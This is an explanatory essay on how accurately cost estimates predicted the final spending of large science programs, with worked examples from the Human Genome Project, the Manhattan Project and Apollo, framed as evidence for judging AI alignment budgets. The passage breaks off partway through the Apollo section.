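# How accurate cost estimates for ambitious science programs have been, and what that implies for AI alignment budgets

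## What it means for a research budget to be accurate

Governments, charities and companies usually approve a large research program based on estimates of what it will achieve and what it will cost. Once the program ends, both estimates can be compared with what happened. Economists, auditors and project management researchers have made this comparison for weapons, space missions, laboratories and railways, and they mostly find that costs exceeded the estimates. The best-known cases in science are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon, and the Human Genome Project, which read out the sequence of human DNA. Research on fusion power, cancer and Alzheimer's disease has run for decades and has not yet reached its largest goals.

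The same comparison is relevant to AI alignment, a younger field of research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) quotes how the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the problem: "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" People have begun to propose budgets for this work, but nobody has finished it, so much of the evidence on how far to trust those budgets comes from older programs.

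Whether an old estimate was accurate depends on which estimate is compared with which spending total. Most programs had several estimates, and there is usually more than one defensible total for what they spent.

### The cost ratio

Suppose a country's science ministry asks the legislature for $100 million to build an observatory, which ends up costing $120 million. The cost ratio is the final cost divided by the estimate, or 1.2. Cost growth is the ratio minus one, written as a percentage, or 20%. If the observatory had cost $90 million, the ratio would be 0.9 and the cost growth −10%, meaning the project came in under budget.

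The ratio of a late cost estimate to an early one is easy to confuse with the percentage growth between them. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) compared early and late cost estimates for 22 items of American military equipment. After adjustments, the late estimates were on average 2.4 or 3.2 times the early ones, depending on who made the adjustments. The paper then gives the excess as "some 240 to 300 per cent", but those ratios mean growth of 140% and 220%.

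### Four choices that decide the result

Anyone calculating a cost ratio has to choose which estimate to start from, which costs to count, which year's prices to use, and which scope to assume (the work and results a budget covers).

The ratio depends first on which estimate is used. Two years before the ministry requested $100 million for the observatory, a short study by a group of astronomers put the telescope and instruments at $80 million. Later, once engineers had a preliminary design, the legislature approved a baseline of $130 million. (A baseline is the formally approved cost, schedule and scope against which a project is then measured.) The final cost of $120 million was 1.5 times the astronomers' estimate, 1.2 times the ministry's request and 0.92 times the baseline. The ministry can therefore report that it finished 8% under budget, even though the observatory cost 50% more than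 the public first heard.

NASA works in much this order. Its project teams make preliminary estimates, and the agency sets a baseline only at the end of preliminary design, according to *NASA* (2026), a yearly review by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). If the estimated development cost later rises 30% or more above the baseline, NASA sets a new one, and a project that looks late or expensive against the old baseline may look acceptable against the new one. The radar satellite NISAR, for example, launched in July 2025, nine months after its revised date and more than two and a half years after its original one.

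The effect is clearest when several studies measure the same project. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) reviewed ten earlier studies and related analyses. For the Chandra X-ray telescope, one study had found cost growth of 5%, another −2% and another 194%. The 194% figure covered growth from the project's beginning to 1992, before NASA cut the mission back. The other two studies disagreed even though they counted the same phases of development. The Council found that costs generally grow more when measured from an earlier estimate. It therefore recommended that NASA, Congress and the White House budget office all measure from an estimate made at the preliminary design review. This would make missions comparable, but it would leave out any growth before the review, which a legislature would want to know about when deciding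 whether to begin a project.

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) argues for measuring overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, two critics of their work on transport projects, had objected that this starting point inflates overruns, and preferred the budget at the signing of contracts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract budget suits a study of how well builders perform, but cannot show whether the people who approved a project were well informed, because it did not exist when they decided. The reply seems right, and it also applies to research, because a funder who wants to know how far to trust a proposal needs the figures that earlier funders had when they decided. Finding those figures takes some care, since formal approval often comes long after a project has passed its point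 of no return. Overruns are typically a good deal higher when measured from the real decision than from the formal approval.

The observatory's baseline of $130 million covered both the telescope and the building on the mountain. The ministry's figure of $120 million leaves out the building, because the ministry paid the $25 million for it from a separate construction account. Including the building, the project cost $145 million, 12% over the baseline. Government astronomers also drew $20 million in salaries while they worked on it, and a foreign partner gave a camera worth $25 million, which brings the total cost to everyone to $190 million. That total can't be used to judge the accuracy of an estimate, because no estimate covered all of those items.

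The broadest standard is the life-cycle estimate, which GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates* defines as every past, present and future cost from first concept to disposal, whoever pays. Published totals often cover less. Apollo's direct costs came to $20.6 billion, but Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, reaches $25.8 billion by adding ground facilities, salaries and overhead. NASA's total for the NISAR satellite excludes the rocket, which India's space agency supplied. One study of Gravity Probe B, a physics satellite, counted costs only from fiscal year 1994, but NASA had by then already spent $128 million on concepts and technology, according to the National Research Council.

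Projects can also move money from one account to another. NASA's IMAP probe launched in September 2025, three months ahead of its committed date, with $22.2 million of its development reserves unspent. GAO reports that the project moved that money into operations, where a little over half covered cost increases that managers had already identified. Development came in under its baseline, but the mission as a whole saved less than development did.

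Adjusting for inflation can reverse the result again. Current dollars are the amounts actually paid each year, and constant dollars are those amounts converted to the prices of a single year. Suppose the observatory's baseline used prices from the year of approval, and a dollar spent during construction bought, on average, what 87 cents had bought then. The $145 million becomes $126 million in constant dollars, and the project is 3% under budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues insist on using the same price level for the estimate and the actual cost, since otherwise the ratio between them reflects inflation as well as the planners' errors.

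In GAO's scheme, a budget estimate already includes inflation for the years ahead. Comparing it with a final cost converted to constant dollars therefore removes inflation from only one side and understates cost growth. The choice of price index also matters. Dreier converts Apollo's spending with an index designed for aerospace projects and rejects consumer prices, which track household goods.

The last factor is scope. The legislature approved an observatory with four instruments, but it opened with three. The missing instrument accounted for $15 million of the baseline, so the estimate for the three-instrument observatory was $115 million, and $126 million is 10% over that.

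| Comparison | Estimate | Final cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomers' early study | $80 million | $120 million | 1.50 |
| Ministry's request | $100 million | $120 million | 1.20 |
| Approved baseline, final cost without the building | $130 million | $120 million | 0.92 |
| Approved baseline, final cost with the building | $130 million | $145 million | 1.12 |
| The same, in constant dollars | $130 million | $126 million | 0.97 |
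| The same, without the fourth instrument in the estimate | $115 million | $126 million | 1.10 |

All of these ratios use correct numbers, but only the last row compares figures that cover the same costs and scope in the same prices. Even that row uses the latest and highest of the three estimates as its starting point.

Changes of scope also give estimators a defense. Marshall and Meckling write that when a weapon cost far more than predicted, the estimator could always answer that the estimate was for a different design. Nobody had built the original design, so nobody could prove otherwise. Marshall and Meckling rejected this defense. They thought it was fair to judge the estimate as the price of a certain performance by a certain date, because the officials choosing among weapons had used it that way. Their argument is strongest where the design changed because the first version did not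 work, and weaker where the customer asked for more, which they say also happened.

Such adjustments can cut the ratio by more than half. The mean ratio for the 22 items was 6.5 before any adjustment. Two analysts corrected the same raw data for inflation and for the number of units bought, and got means of 3.2 and 2.4. For one missile, the ratio fell from 57.6 to 14.7 in one analysis and to 6.4 in the other. The early estimates were still far too low in both analyses. When errors are as large as the missile's, the choice of adjustments affects only the size of the overrun, but in the invented observatory the error is small enough that the choice determines whether there was an overrun at all.

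Analysts can adjust cost comparisons too much. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, an appendix published by Cambridge University Press, lists explanations common in reviews of large projects: design changes, increases in scope, and rising prices. An analyst who corrects for all of them will find few overruns left. For someone deciding whether to fund a program, the useful comparison is between the actual cost and the estimate available when the decision was made, for the result proposed at that time, adjusted for general inflation and very little else.

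### Forecasts, spending plans and statements of worth

So far, "estimate" has meant a forecast of what it will cost to reach a goal. In arguments about research budgets, people also use the word for two other things.

A research budget can be a spending plan, which sets out how much money will flow and when. GAO's *The Importance of Cost Estimates in Establishing Budgets* treats the plan as something that managers should build on an approved forecast. A program can follow its spending plan exactly even if its forecast was wrong. An institute that receives $50 million a year for five years and spends $250 million has kept to its plan, whatever it discovered. A legal limit on spending is also not a forecast. The US Navy had a cost cap of $11.4 billion for its second Ford-class aircraft carrier, and an estimate that assumed a cut in labor hours without precedent in 50 years of carrier building.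 GAO concluded that the estimate did not show that the Navy could meet the cap.

The other kind of budget figure states what a goal is worth. Jones asks how much the United States should be willing to spend to lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. With further assumptions about how well spending works, the recommended spending in Jones's main case is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. If the assumed risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the recommendation drops to 8.3%, although the salaries and computers needed for the work would cost the same. The main case also assumes that no amount of money can remove half of the risk, so 15.8% is not the price of making AI safe. Jones could be wrong about the risk, the value of a life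 or the effect of spending, but the figure can't be too low or too high in the way a cost forecast can, because it doesn't predict what the work will cost.

### Programs with and without a known method

Some cost forecasts rest on much more information than others. When a program has a known method, planners can say at the start which steps will reach the goal, even if the engineering is new. Without a known method, the goal depends on discoveries that nobody can list in advance. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing on how to prioritize problems of unknown difficulty, gives an example of each. Giving a laptop to every child is hard, but a planner could estimate the resources fairly well. Nobody knows the difficulty of building an economical fusion reactor, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt groups fusion with the problem of writing down a concrete description of human values, which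 is closely related to alignment.

The boundary is a matter of degree, and a program can cross it. The cost of preventing a disease is guesswork until there is a vaccine, after which a health ministry can estimate it by counting doses and nurses. Sarewitz and Nelson call the vaccine a "standardized core" that later learning and practice can build on, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

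Marshall and Meckling's data give some evidence of how fast errors grow as the method becomes less certain. They had technical experts sort their 22 programs by the size of the advance each one sought. The mean cost ratio was 1.3 or 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 or 1.8 for medium ones, and 3.4 or 5.0 for large ones, with each pair again reflecting the two analysts' adjustments. The groups are small and some of the "final" figures were themselves late estimates, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the upward trend is clear enough. Even the most ambitious of these programs aimed to turn ideas that had already passed experimental tests into working equipment. Marshall and Meckling left out basic research to keep their subject manageable, and added that it was no less uncertain. A forecaster facing a problem without a known method therefore cannot simply use their ratios to correct an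 estimate.

Such a program may also leave nothing to measure the forecast against, because a cost ratio requires a final cost, which is known only when the work is finished. NASA has a mild form of this problem now. In early 2026 it paused or stopped three projects in its Artemis lunar program, including Gateway, a planned station in orbit around the Moon, and GAO could not report on their cost performance until NASA decided what would become of them. That decision will resolve the problem for NASA, but no decision can establish the cost of a discovery that has not been made, and Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible to solve. Suppose planners forecast $10 billion for a cure and researchers have spent $30 billion without finding one. The cost ratio is some unknown number above 3 if a cure is possible, and undefined if it is not.

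## Checking a claim of finishing under budget: the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project ran officially from October 1990 to April 2003, and because it had a definite end, its final cost can be compared with its estimate. Its main task was to read the order of the roughly 3 billion pairs of chemical units, called bases, in human DNA. Most of the American money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), through what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), and the rest came from the Department of Energy. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), Congress was told at the outset that the project would cost about $3 billion in fiscal 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. The institute reported that the project finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion in the same dollars, a cost ratio of 0.9.

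Biologists had been sequencing DNA since the 1970s, so the project had a known method, though it was slow and expensive. In *The Human Genome Project*, a history of how the program won its funding, Cook-Deegan writes that the remaining problems seemed likely to be solved without conceptual breakthroughs. Planners could therefore count the units of work in advance, and their main uncertainty was the price of each unit.

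### Where the $3 billion came from

The estimate of about $3 billion first drew wide attention in June 1986, at a meeting of molecular biologists at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Walter Gilbert, who had helped invent one of the two main sequencing methods, based it on a cost of $1 per base pair for the whole sequence. He also put the labor at 30,000 person-years, or $100,000 per person-year.

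The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on the price per base, and estimates of that price differ by a factor of ten. The National Science Foundation's *A chart showing the change in DNA sequencing costs* puts it at about $10 in 1986. A panel advising the Department of Energy used $1 for commercial laboratories in 1987.

The panel's plan, published as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987), showed how much the cost depended on technology. The panel wanted to read both strands of the DNA as a check on accuracy, which doubled the count to 6 billion bases. Reading them would cost $6 billion at $1 a base, $1 billion at the 17 cents expected of new Japanese machines, and only $60 million at a hoped-for 1 cent. None of these sums included finding the DNA fragments and putting them in order, which the panel thought might be half the final cost.

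The panel proposed spending about $500 million on technology and estimated the total at about $1 billion. Its proposed annual spending rose from $20 million in 1988 to $200 million in 1993, adding up to $1.02 billion by the end of 1995. In return, the panel promised maps of every chromosome, the sequence of at least one, and enough capacity to read ten million bases a day. At that rate, reading both strands of the genome would take about another 600 days, so the $1 billion was mostly for preparation.

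Cook-Deegan describes how the panel arrived at $200 million a year. Its members had been discussing what they could do with $20 million to $40 million, the most they thought politically possible. Then the biologist Leroy Hood arrived late from a delayed flight with handwritten notes calling for $200 million to $300 million. After a shocked silence and some argument over details, the panel settled on $200 million.

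A National Research Council committee also arrived at $3 billion in its 1988 report. The geneticist David Botstein drew up options of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million a year, with completion in 2025 at the lowest rate and in 2000 at the highest. He based them mainly on how many people in how many laboratories each sum would support. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected that members would pick the middle option to seem reasonable, and proposed a fourth of $500 million. The members gave their views in turn, and on the second round they converged on about $200 million. The committee recommended spending that sum each year for 15 years. It divided the annual budget into $60 million for ten centers, $60 million for grants and technology, $55 million for construction and equipment in the early years, and $25 million for administration and shared services.

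Researchers could calculate some of this, because they had several years of experience with genetic markers, the landmarks used in mapping, and knew roughly what each one cost. They had much less evidence about sequencing costs, and Cook-Deegan calls the estimates "highly subjective intuitions". The panels' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Hood advised both, as well as a third group at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. That office declined to project costs beyond five years and considered projections beyond two highly suspect.

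The total also stayed at $3 billion while the work it covered and the prices it was based on changed. Gilbert's figure covered only sequencing, in 1986 prices, while the Council's also included maps, other organisms, new technology and administration. By the time the figure became a promise to Congress, it was in fiscal 1991 dollars, although consumer prices had risen 24% since 1986. The total would probably have changed if it had been recalculated at each step.

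### Adding up the spending

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* lists what both agencies spent each year from fiscal 1988 to 2003. The entries add up to $3.80 billion in current dollars, of which the NIH supplied $2.79 billion and the Energy Department $1.02 billion. (The printed total for 2002 is $2.5 million lower than the sum of its two parts. The table below uses the sum.)

Multiplying each year's spending by the 1991 price level and dividing by that year's price level converts it to 1991 dollars. The price levels are the US consumer price index for all urban consumers, averaged over each calendar year. Fiscal years start three months earlier, but the mismatch affects both price levels and mostly cancels out. For example, the $437.0 million spent in 2003 becomes $437.0 million × 136.2 ÷ 184.0 = $323.5 million.

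| Fiscal year | US funding, $ million | Price index | In 1991 dollars, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 27.9 | 118.3 | 32.1 |
| 1989 | 46.7 | 124.0 | 51.3 |
| 1990 | 86.7 | 130.7 | 90.3 |
| 1991 | 134.8 | 136.2 | 134.8 |
| 1992 | 164.2 | 140.3 | 159.4 |
| 1993 | 169.1 | 144.5 | 159.4 |
| 1994 | 190.3 | 148.2 | 174.9 |
| 1995 | 222.5 | 152.4 | 198.8 |
| 1996 | 243.2 | 156.9 | 211.1 |
| 1997 | 266.8 | 160.5 | 226.4 |
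| 1998 | 303.8 | 163.0 | 253.9 |
| 1999 | 315.6 | 166.6 | 258.0 |
| 2000 | 360.6 | 172.2 | 285.2 |
| 2001 | 394.8 | 177.1 | 303.6 |
| 2002 | 436.8 | 179.9 | 330.7 |
| 2003 | 437.0 | 184.0 | 323.5 |
| Total | 3,801 | | 3,193 |

The total is $3.19 billion, 6% over the estimate instead of 10% under. The difference may come from which years count. The project officially began with fiscal 1991, so the three years of preparation could arguably be left out, and it ended about halfway through fiscal 2003.

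| Years counted | Current dollars | 1991 dollars | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2003 | $3.80 billion | $3.19 billion | 1.06 |
| 1991 to 2003 | $3.64 billion | $3.02 billion | 1.01 |
| 1991 to 2002, plus half of 2003 | $3.42 billion | $2.86 billion | 0.95 |
| 1991 to 2002 | $3.20 billion | $2.70 billion | 0.90 |

The last row matches the official figure, which suggests but does not prove that the official total left out the final year. A different price index could also explain part of the gap. If biomedical research prices rose one percentage point a year faster than consumer prices, the 16-year total would be $3.0 billion. The price index for the whole economy, which rose more slowly than consumer prices, instead raises the total to about $3.3 billion.

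The price year assumed for the original estimate matters about as much. If the Council's $200 million a year was in 1988 prices, its $3 billion total was worth $3.45 billion in 1991 dollars, and the project cost 8% less than that even with all 16 years counted.

Official pages disagree about whose spending the $2.7 billion covers. NHGRI's question-and-answer page, *The Human Genome Project*, gives it as the cost to the NIH alone, but the NIH's share in the Energy Department's table is only $2.32 billion in 1991 dollars. Without adjusting for inflation, the NIH's share is $2.79 billion, which is much closer, so someone may have confused the two figures. The NHGRI page also quotes a study by the research firm Battelle that put federal investment in the project at $5.4 billion in 2012 dollars. Converted with the consumer price index, that is $3.2 billion in 1991 dollars, almost exactly the total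 in the table.

The table also omits construction, which the U.S. Department of Energy calls a very small part of the budget but which the Council's estimate included. It leaves out everything that other countries spent, too. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, an account of the work of NIH staff by Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, reports that the NHGRI and Britain's Wellcome Trust together funded most of the large-scale human sequencing. A French group, Généthon, led the work on the final genetic map, and European funders paid for most of the yeast genome. Foreign spending of $300 million would cancel the saving the NHGRI reported. A later NHGRI fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, is more cautious than the 2003 announcement, saying that precise accounting was difficult across so many funders and that most people agree $3 billion is close to the right number.

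American spending on the Human Genome Project was within about 10% of the estimate, and whether it was over or under depends on defensible choices about how to compare the two. That is remarkably accurate for a program that began without the technology it needed.

### Why the estimate held

The project finished under budget mainly because sequencing became far cheaper. Oak Ridge National Laboratory records a 1998 goal of less than 25 cents per finished base and an achieved cost of less than 9 cents by November 2002. At 9 cents a base, sequencing the 2.85 billion bases in the finished sequence would cost about $260 million. At $1 a base it would cost $2.85 billion, nearly the whole budget, and at $10, the NSF's figure for 1986, it would cost $28.5 billion.

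The $260 million figure understates what the project spent on sequencing, because the earlier bases cost more. But it fits the Energy Department's statement that human sequencing took only a small fraction of the budget. The rest went to maps, technology, computing, the genomes of other organisms, studies of disease, and research on ethics and law, which received 3% to 5%.

Guyer and colleagues say the price of sequencing fell at least 100,000-fold. To end at 9 cents a base, it would have had to start at about $9,000 or more. That may have been the price in the early 1970s, when Gilbert's laboratory needed two people and two years to read 24 base pairs. Between 1986 and 2002, however, the price fell about tenfold if it started at $1 a base, or about a hundredfold if it started at $10.

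David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate and early skeptic, estimated that the sequence would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says this would have been about right if technology had stayed at its 1985 level. A hundred years at $200 million a year is $20 billion, the same order of magnitude as the cost at $10 a base. Baltimore's forecast was reasonable for the methods of the time, but it failed because the planners intended to replace them.

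The planners also budgeted for replacing existing technology. Technology was about half of the Energy Department panel's $1 billion, and the National Research Council wanted component projects to have the potential to improve the scale or efficiency of the work five- to tenfold. The order of the work also helped, since the project began with maps and the smaller genomes of bacteria, yeast and worms. In 1994 two leading sequencers proposed starting on human DNA at large scale, years before the NIH had planned to. The agency instead funded three-year pilot projects to test cost, quality and the ability to expand before it decided on full production. As a result, laboratories did most of the sequencing when it was cheapest. Only about a fifth of the genome had reached the finished standard when the working draft was announced, and the rest took about two more years.

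Some of the improvement came from outside the budget. A private company, Applied Biosystems, developed the automated machines that produced most of the data, and the federal total excludes whatever the company spent of its own money. The planners had good reason to expect cheaper sequencing because automation had already begun, but they could not know that the price would fall far enough. An estimate can reasonably rely on a falling unit price, as a budget that counts on cheaper AI work would, but only for work that people can already divide into units.

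The form of the budget also made a large overrun unlikely. The Council had recommended a yearly sum, and Congress voted money one year at a time, sometimes by simple bargaining. For fiscal 1988 the House offered the NIH $30 million, the Senate offered $6 million, and they settled on the midpoint of $18 million, which later cuts reduced to $17.2 million. Managers of a program funded this way fit the work to the money they get, so they finish later or produce less if the work proves harder than expected, and can do more if it proves easier.

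The genome project's managers changed the work as they went, revising the goals in a series of multiyear plans. When a better kind of marker let them finish the genetic map, they moved the money to other mapping. By the end, the project had also produced a draft of the mouse genome, an initial draft of the rat genome and a catalog of more than 3 million human genetic variations. The NHGRI called such results a bonus. They were useful, and some of the savings from cheaper sequencing could have gone into producing them.

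Annual spending varied, however. In 1991 dollars, it stayed below $200 million until fiscal 1996 and then rose to about $330 million in 2002. The program started more slowly than the Council wanted and later spent well above the recommended rate. The final total was therefore close to $3 billion partly by chance, and the date and quality of the sequence are better evidence that the planners judged the task well.

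### What counted as finished

When the consortium of laboratories called the sequence "finished" in 2003, it meant that the sequence had fewer than one error per 10,000 bases and had gaps only in regions that the technology of the time could not read reliably. The project met that standard, and the sequence covered about 99% of the parts of the genome that contain genes, with fewer than 400 gaps. Bruce Alberts, who had chaired the Council's committee, recalled that in 1988 its members had been unsure whether even 99.9% accuracy was possible.

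The standard left out whatever the available machines could not sequence, though. The sequence covered 92% of the whole genome, according to the NHGRI fact sheet. The missing parts were mostly long, repetitive stretches, and another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, did not announce the first complete sequence until March 31, 2022. If the goal was to sequence every base in the human genome, the project did not reach it with its $3 billion, and the work ended more than 16 years after the original deadline.

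The Energy Department's panel had anticipated this exception in 1987, when it wrote that long stretches of repetitive DNA might not need detailed sequencing. Stopping at 92% was a sensible use of money, because the remaining regions seemed to contain few genes and needed new methods more than additional machines. In a cost comparison, however, the $3 billion is the cost of sequencing nearly all the genes, not the whole genome. Adding 8% to that figure would understate the cost of completion, because the missing regions were the hardest to sequence.

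### The effect of a competitor

In spring 1998 a private company, later known as Celera, told the public project's leaders that it would sequence the human genome by 2001 and sell access to the data. It planned to break up the whole genome at random, read the pieces and have computers reassemble them, without first mapping the fragments. The public laboratories spent that summer testing both approaches. In October they published a new plan that called for a working draft by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003, two years earlier than before. The project finished in April 2003, well ahead of the original deadline but roughly on time by the 1998 plan.

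*Notes from a Revolution* argues that the project would probably not have ended so early without Celera. The company's entry clearly changed the order of work, because the public project had not planned to publish a draft of the whole genome first. Its effect on the final date is less certain, because NHGRI staff were already preparing to expand sequencing in 1999 and had invited applications in January 1998, before they heard of the company's plans.

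The yearly totals, which exclude Celera's spending, show no sign that competition raised American spending sharply. In current dollars, funding grew about 12% a year from 1994 to 1998 and 9.5% a year from 1998 to 2002. The race may still have added costs within those totals, since laboratories had to produce a draft with about 150,000 gaps and then return to finish it.

Finishing early also directly lowered the ratio of actual to estimated cost. If the project had continued through fiscal 2005 at its 2003 rate, it would have cost another $650 million in 1991 dollars, and its 16-year total of $3.19 billion would have risen to $3.84 billion, 28% over the estimate. The early finish did not save taxpayers that money, because the NHGRI continued its large-scale sequencing program after 2003 with other genomes.

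## Choosing which first estimate to judge: the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Most accounts of the Human Genome Project compare its cost with the same $3 billion estimate, but the Manhattan Project and Apollo have no agreed first estimate. In 1941 and 1942, American leaders saw estimates for the atomic bomb ranging from $50 million to $400 million, and the project eventually cost about $2 billion. Estimates for landing people on the Moon ranged from $1.5 billion to $46 billion, and the work cost between $20.6 billion and $28 billion, depending on what counts as Apollo. A writer can choose an estimate that makes either program look like a huge overrun, or one that makes Apollo look very accurately estimated.

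### The sums put to Roosevelt

On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, discussed the cost and duration of a bomb project with President Franklin Roosevelt, according to OSTI's official history *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back for permission before starting production.

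On November 6, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941), led by the physicist Arthur Compton, reported that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. Separating it from ordinary uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history. The committee's highest estimate for the amount of material was 50 times its lowest, but its highest estimate for the cost was only twice its lowest, so the cost range was almost certainly too narrow. Bush warned Roosevelt that the costs rested on very rough estimates.

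Bush's next figure was much smaller because it covered only pilot plants. In December 1941 he estimated that they would cost $4 million or $5 million, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, and said the Army should take over once full-scale construction began. By June 1942 Bush had an $85 million plan. According to the physicist Cameron Reed, who has studied the project's archives, it would pay for a centrifuge plant, a pilot plant for a second separation method, an electromagnetic plant for a third, a heavy water plant, a reactor, and more research. Roosevelt wrote "OK" on the covering letter.

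The first estimate for the whole program came six months later. Bush and the Military Policy Committee (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, put the cost at about $400 million, including running the plants. They added that the exact amount "cannot be estimated at this time even approximately".

The choice among these figures depends on when Roosevelt decided to build the bomb. *The Manhattan Project* describes a series of small commitments and places the essential ones in January 1942, when Roosevelt approved a report that Bush had sent in November. If that is right, the Academy's estimate is the one to judge. But the evidence for the January date is a handwritten note, and Reed argues that the month could just as well be June, in which case Roosevelt was approving the $85 million plan.

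Reed thinks the date makes little difference to history, and it barely changes the cost ratio. By the end of 1945 the project had spent $1.89 billion, which is 22 times the June figure and 19 to 38 times the Academy's. Both comparisons exaggerate the error, because the Academy priced only uranium separation and the June plan included only a pilot version of one of the largest plants. The separation plants alone eventually cost about $1 billion, 10 to 20 times the Academy's figure. Inflation explains little of the increase, since consumer prices rose only about 10% between 1942 and 1945.

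The ratio falls to 4.7 when measured from the estimate of December 1942, the month Roosevelt approved full-scale construction. The $500 million he authorized that month was permission to spend and doesn't show what anyone expected the bomb to cost. Only the December estimate has the same scope as the final total, so 4.7 is the best single measure of the estimators' error. It is a poor guide to what Roosevelt knew when he committed the country, because by December the Army had joined the work and was already buying land.

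### Why the bomb cost so much more than the December estimate

The December report priced each production route separately. Two separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Gaseous diffusion pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and the electromagnetic method bent beams of uranium with magnets. A third used reactors, then called piles, to turn uranium into plutonium, which physicists expected to be explosive too. Heavy water was a material for a different reactor design.

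| Item | Estimate, December 1942 | Spent by the end of 1945 | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $150 million | $512 million | 3.4 |
| Reactors for plutonium | $100 million | $390 million | 3.9 |
| Electromagnetic separation | $10 million | $478 million | 48 |
| Heavy water | $20 million | $27 million | 1.3 |
| Everything else | $120 million | $483 million | 4.0 |
| Total | $400 million | $1,890 million | 4.7 |

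The plant estimates covered only construction, while the spending figures also include operation, so the ratios for single routes are somewhat too high. Construction still accounted for most of the spending. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later told a Senate committee that it had spent or committed $1.595 billion on plants and facilities by mid-1945.

The electromagnetic plant grew the most because the planners had not meant to build a large one. A panel of industrial engineers had just concluded that the method was impractical, since producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 separating units. The $10 million was for the plant the panel wanted instead, which would have 110 units and make small samples for physicists. The Army later expanded the method into one of its main sources of bomb material. The ratio is still 3.6 when the electromagnetic plant is excluded from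 both columns, so the change of plan explains only part of the overrun.

Bush's committee gave two reasons why its own estimate had risen so much since June. Physicists had raised their estimate of the size of an efficient bomb from between 5 and 10 kilograms to about 25, so supplying bombs required bigger plants. The June figures had also assumed that the four competing methods would shrink to one or two within six months, which in effect counted on research to show quickly which methods would fail. Only the centrifuge had dropped out, and the committee did not think it safe to drop another.

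The committee was also ordering factories before anyone knew whether they would work, so the December figures were prices for designs that did not yet exist. The diffusion plant was to have 4,600 stages, and the committee did not intend to wait for a ten-stage test plant that would not be ready until the middle of 1943. In peacetime, an engineer would have finished the test plant before pricing the large one. The panel specified helium-cooled reactors, but the builders switched to water. Physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better and said that only a full bomb's worth could make them surer, so settling the question meant building most of the factory.

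Research accounted for less than 8% of the total. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, cost $74 million, and other research and development cost $70 million. Earlier in 1942 the scientists had expected to finish their research program for $10 million to $17 million, even if they kept working on all five methods then under study until the end of the year. Their research also cost several times the estimate, but few people remember that overrun because the factories cost so much more.

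With hindsight, the reactor route alone would have been enough. The reactors and Los Alamos produced the bomb tested in New Mexico in July 1945 and the one dropped on Nagasaki, and together they cost $464 million, excluding ore, other research and overhead. Nobody could have known in 1942 that the reactors would be enough, and the panel then rated diffusion as the most likely route to succeed. The other routes provided the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and a backup in case the reactors failed. The cost of that backup counts as an overrun in a cost ratio, although a government that feared a German bomb had good reason to pay for it.

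The schedule forecast was much better than the cost forecast. The committee saw an extremely small chance of producing bombs before June 1944 and a good chance of doing so by the end of June 1945. The first test came on July 16, 1945. Bush had told Roosevelt to expect enough material for six bombs in the first half of that year, which was too optimistic, but a delay of weeks is small compared with a cost ratio of nearly five. Groves adjusted the spending to help win the war, whereas the genome project's managers adjusted the work to fit a yearly budget.

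### Where Apollo's estimates came from

Apollo's cost estimates are usually presented as a series of rising figures. *NASA's Joint Confidence Level Paradox* (Butts and Linton, 2009), presented to a NASA symposium on cost estimating, starts the series at $1.5 billion. In its account, NASA's estimators raised the figure to about $7 billion in 1961, managers padded that to between $10 billion and $12 billion, and the agency's administrator, James Webb, changed it to $20 billion within hours. The final cost reported to Congress was $25.4 billion. *Double It, Double It Again, and Again, and Once More* (Pielke, 2011) reprinted the passage, which has circulated widely since. NASA's own histories support some of the steps better than others.

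The Strategist identifies the $1.5 billion as a 1958 Air Force estimate for a plan to be completed in 1965, so it was not an estimate for Apollo. NASA did not open until October 1958. The Air Force plan was to start by putting a man in orbit and end with a Moon landing, at a time when no country had sent anyone into space.

The $7 billion estimate came from a small group under George Low, NASA's chief of human spaceflight. In January 1961 NASA asked the group to write a paper telling Congress how much a moon landing would cost and how long it would take. Further instructions three days later said that specific dates and costs were "not possible at this time". The group still reported estimates on February 7: $3 billion for the spacecraft and $4 billion for the rockets, with a landing between 1968 and 1971. Robert Seamans, who was NASA's general manager at the time, writes in *Project Apollo*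 (2005) that the group left out the Gemini flights, in which astronauts later practiced for Apollo, and allowed far too little for facilities and operations. He calls the estimates low but the report very valuable.

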